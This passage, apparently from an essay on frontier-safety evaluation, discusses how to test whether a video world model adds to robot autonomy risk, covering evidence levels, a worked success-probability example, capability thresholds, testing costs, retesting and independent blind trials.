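The interval covers only chance variation between individual trials. A second training run from the same weights might produce a better or worse controller, so the company should train each controller several times. Trials may also be less independent than they look, for example if one operator sets up every scene in the same way. Abuelsamen points out that testing a claim about unfamiliar objects requires more objects, because a thousand trials with one new cup mostly measure how the robot handles that cup.

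### From robot success to a threshold

A robot's success rate at short tasks is only a proxy for autonomy risk, because it reveals little about how the robot would behave without supervision. Wang and colleagues distinguish four levels of evidence about the safety of world models, and these help to show how far the tests go:

- Model-level evidence concerns the predictions themselves, such as whether a generated cup falls correctly.
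- Planning-level evidence concerns the choices that follow from the predictions, such as which policy the model ranks first.
- Behaviour-level evidence concerns what happens when a robot acts, including successes and collisions.
- Operational-level evidence concerns sustained use, such as how often people have to intervene and whether the system recovers from failures.

Wang and colleagues stress that good results at one level do not establish good results at another. The conversion, planning and practice tests produce behaviour-level evidence, but the most relevant evidence for autonomy risk would be operational, such as how many hours a robot can work before someone has to step in.

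A threshold also needs to be linked to a specific path to harm. Google DeepMind derives the thresholds in its framework by analysing the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and finding the minimum capabilities a model would need for each. For the scenario where robots replace human workers, an assessor could start from a specific job, such as changing a failed cooling pump in a data centre with no technician present.

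Suppose the repair has 30 steps, and that the controllers from the invented example complete each step with probability 0.50 and 0.35. If a single failure ends the job, both controllers almost never finish, and the uplift of 15 points makes no practical difference. Now suppose that the robot notices its failures and can try each step up to five times without breaking anything. The chance of finishing is then

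[1 − (1 − p)⁵]³⁰

where p is the chance of completing a step on one attempt. This comes to about 39% with Model V and 2% with the alternative. The same uplift can therefore be trivial or decisive, depending on whether the rest of the system can detect a failure and recover from it.

A sensible threshold would therefore consider both how close the whole system is to doing the dangerous job and how much of that ability depends on the video model. A large uplift on tasks with cups and drawers is no cause for alarm if the system is nowhere near doing the dangerous job. And if the system can do that job equally well with a free alternative, withholding the new model would achieve little.

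To test whether generated worlds could speed up AI development, which none of the robot tests addresses, an assessor could adapt the practice test to software agents. One copy of an agent would practise in the generated world, another would use the same amount of computation on ordinary coding tasks, and both would then take a standard autonomy evaluation. If the first copy had a longer time horizon, that would be much more direct evidence of autonomy risk than any result with a robot arm.

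### Effort, cost and retesting

Google DeepMind acknowledges in its framework that others may put significantly more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its testers did, so evaluations need to be conservative. With video models, much of that effort goes into adaptation. *World-in-World* reports that adding recordings of actions and their results improved performance more than switching to a better video generator.

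A tester can estimate the missing ability by running the conversion at several budgets and extending the trend. Yuan and colleagues did something similar by varying the amount of human video in training. A hundredfold increase raised the world-action model's success from 39.6% to 45.4% and the VLA's from 38.3% to 43.8%, so the difference between them hardly changed. In this case a tester with a small budget would have underestimated the robot's ability but not the uplift, which is another reason to report both.

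Training would account for most of the cost. Three runs each for Model V and an open generator would cost about $324,000, three times the earlier estimate for one run of each. The roughly 3,000 trials suggested for the four tests would take one person about three working weeks at 2.4 minutes per trial, the rate in the project that Ma and colleagues cite. Realistic tests of long jobs would take far longer, since 800 attempts at a two-hour repair would occupy a robot for 1,600 hours.

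Small developers could begin with a shorter check. For real robots, Yu, Zhang and colleagues suggest testing whether the model responds correctly to different actions from the same starting point, whether it can rank three to five policies of clearly different strength, and whether the plans it scores highest succeed in practice. Public benchmarks require even fewer resources, but *WorldOracle* (2026) notes that the ones that test usefulness still rely mostly on simulators.

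An assessment will eventually go out of date. Google DeepMind reassesses a later version of a model if it is meaningfully more capable and the change could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. Fine-tuning a video model on robot commands would be an obvious example of such a change. Wang and colleagues recommend comparing the old and new versions on a fixed set of test cases and on any hazards discovered since the last test.

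The baseline also changes over time. If five successive open models each improve a robot's success rate by 8 points over the previous model, none exceeds a 10-point threshold, but together they add 40 points. The developer should therefore also compare each new model with a fixed reference, such as the best open model from the year testing began.

### Who could run the tests

The developer is best placed to run the conversion and practice tests because it has the weights and knows about any private uses. But it also has a reason to want a low result, which it could get by putting more effort into the alternative than into its own model. University robotics groups already make comparisons like these and could do so independently. They would need a closed model's weights for a full conversion, but they could run the planning, practice and ranking tests without them if the developer offered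 an interface that accepts actions.

The developer could also train the controllers and leave the robot trials to an outside laboratory, which would not know which controller was which. The laboratory would choose the tasks and keep them secret until the trials began, so that the developer could not prepare either controller for them.
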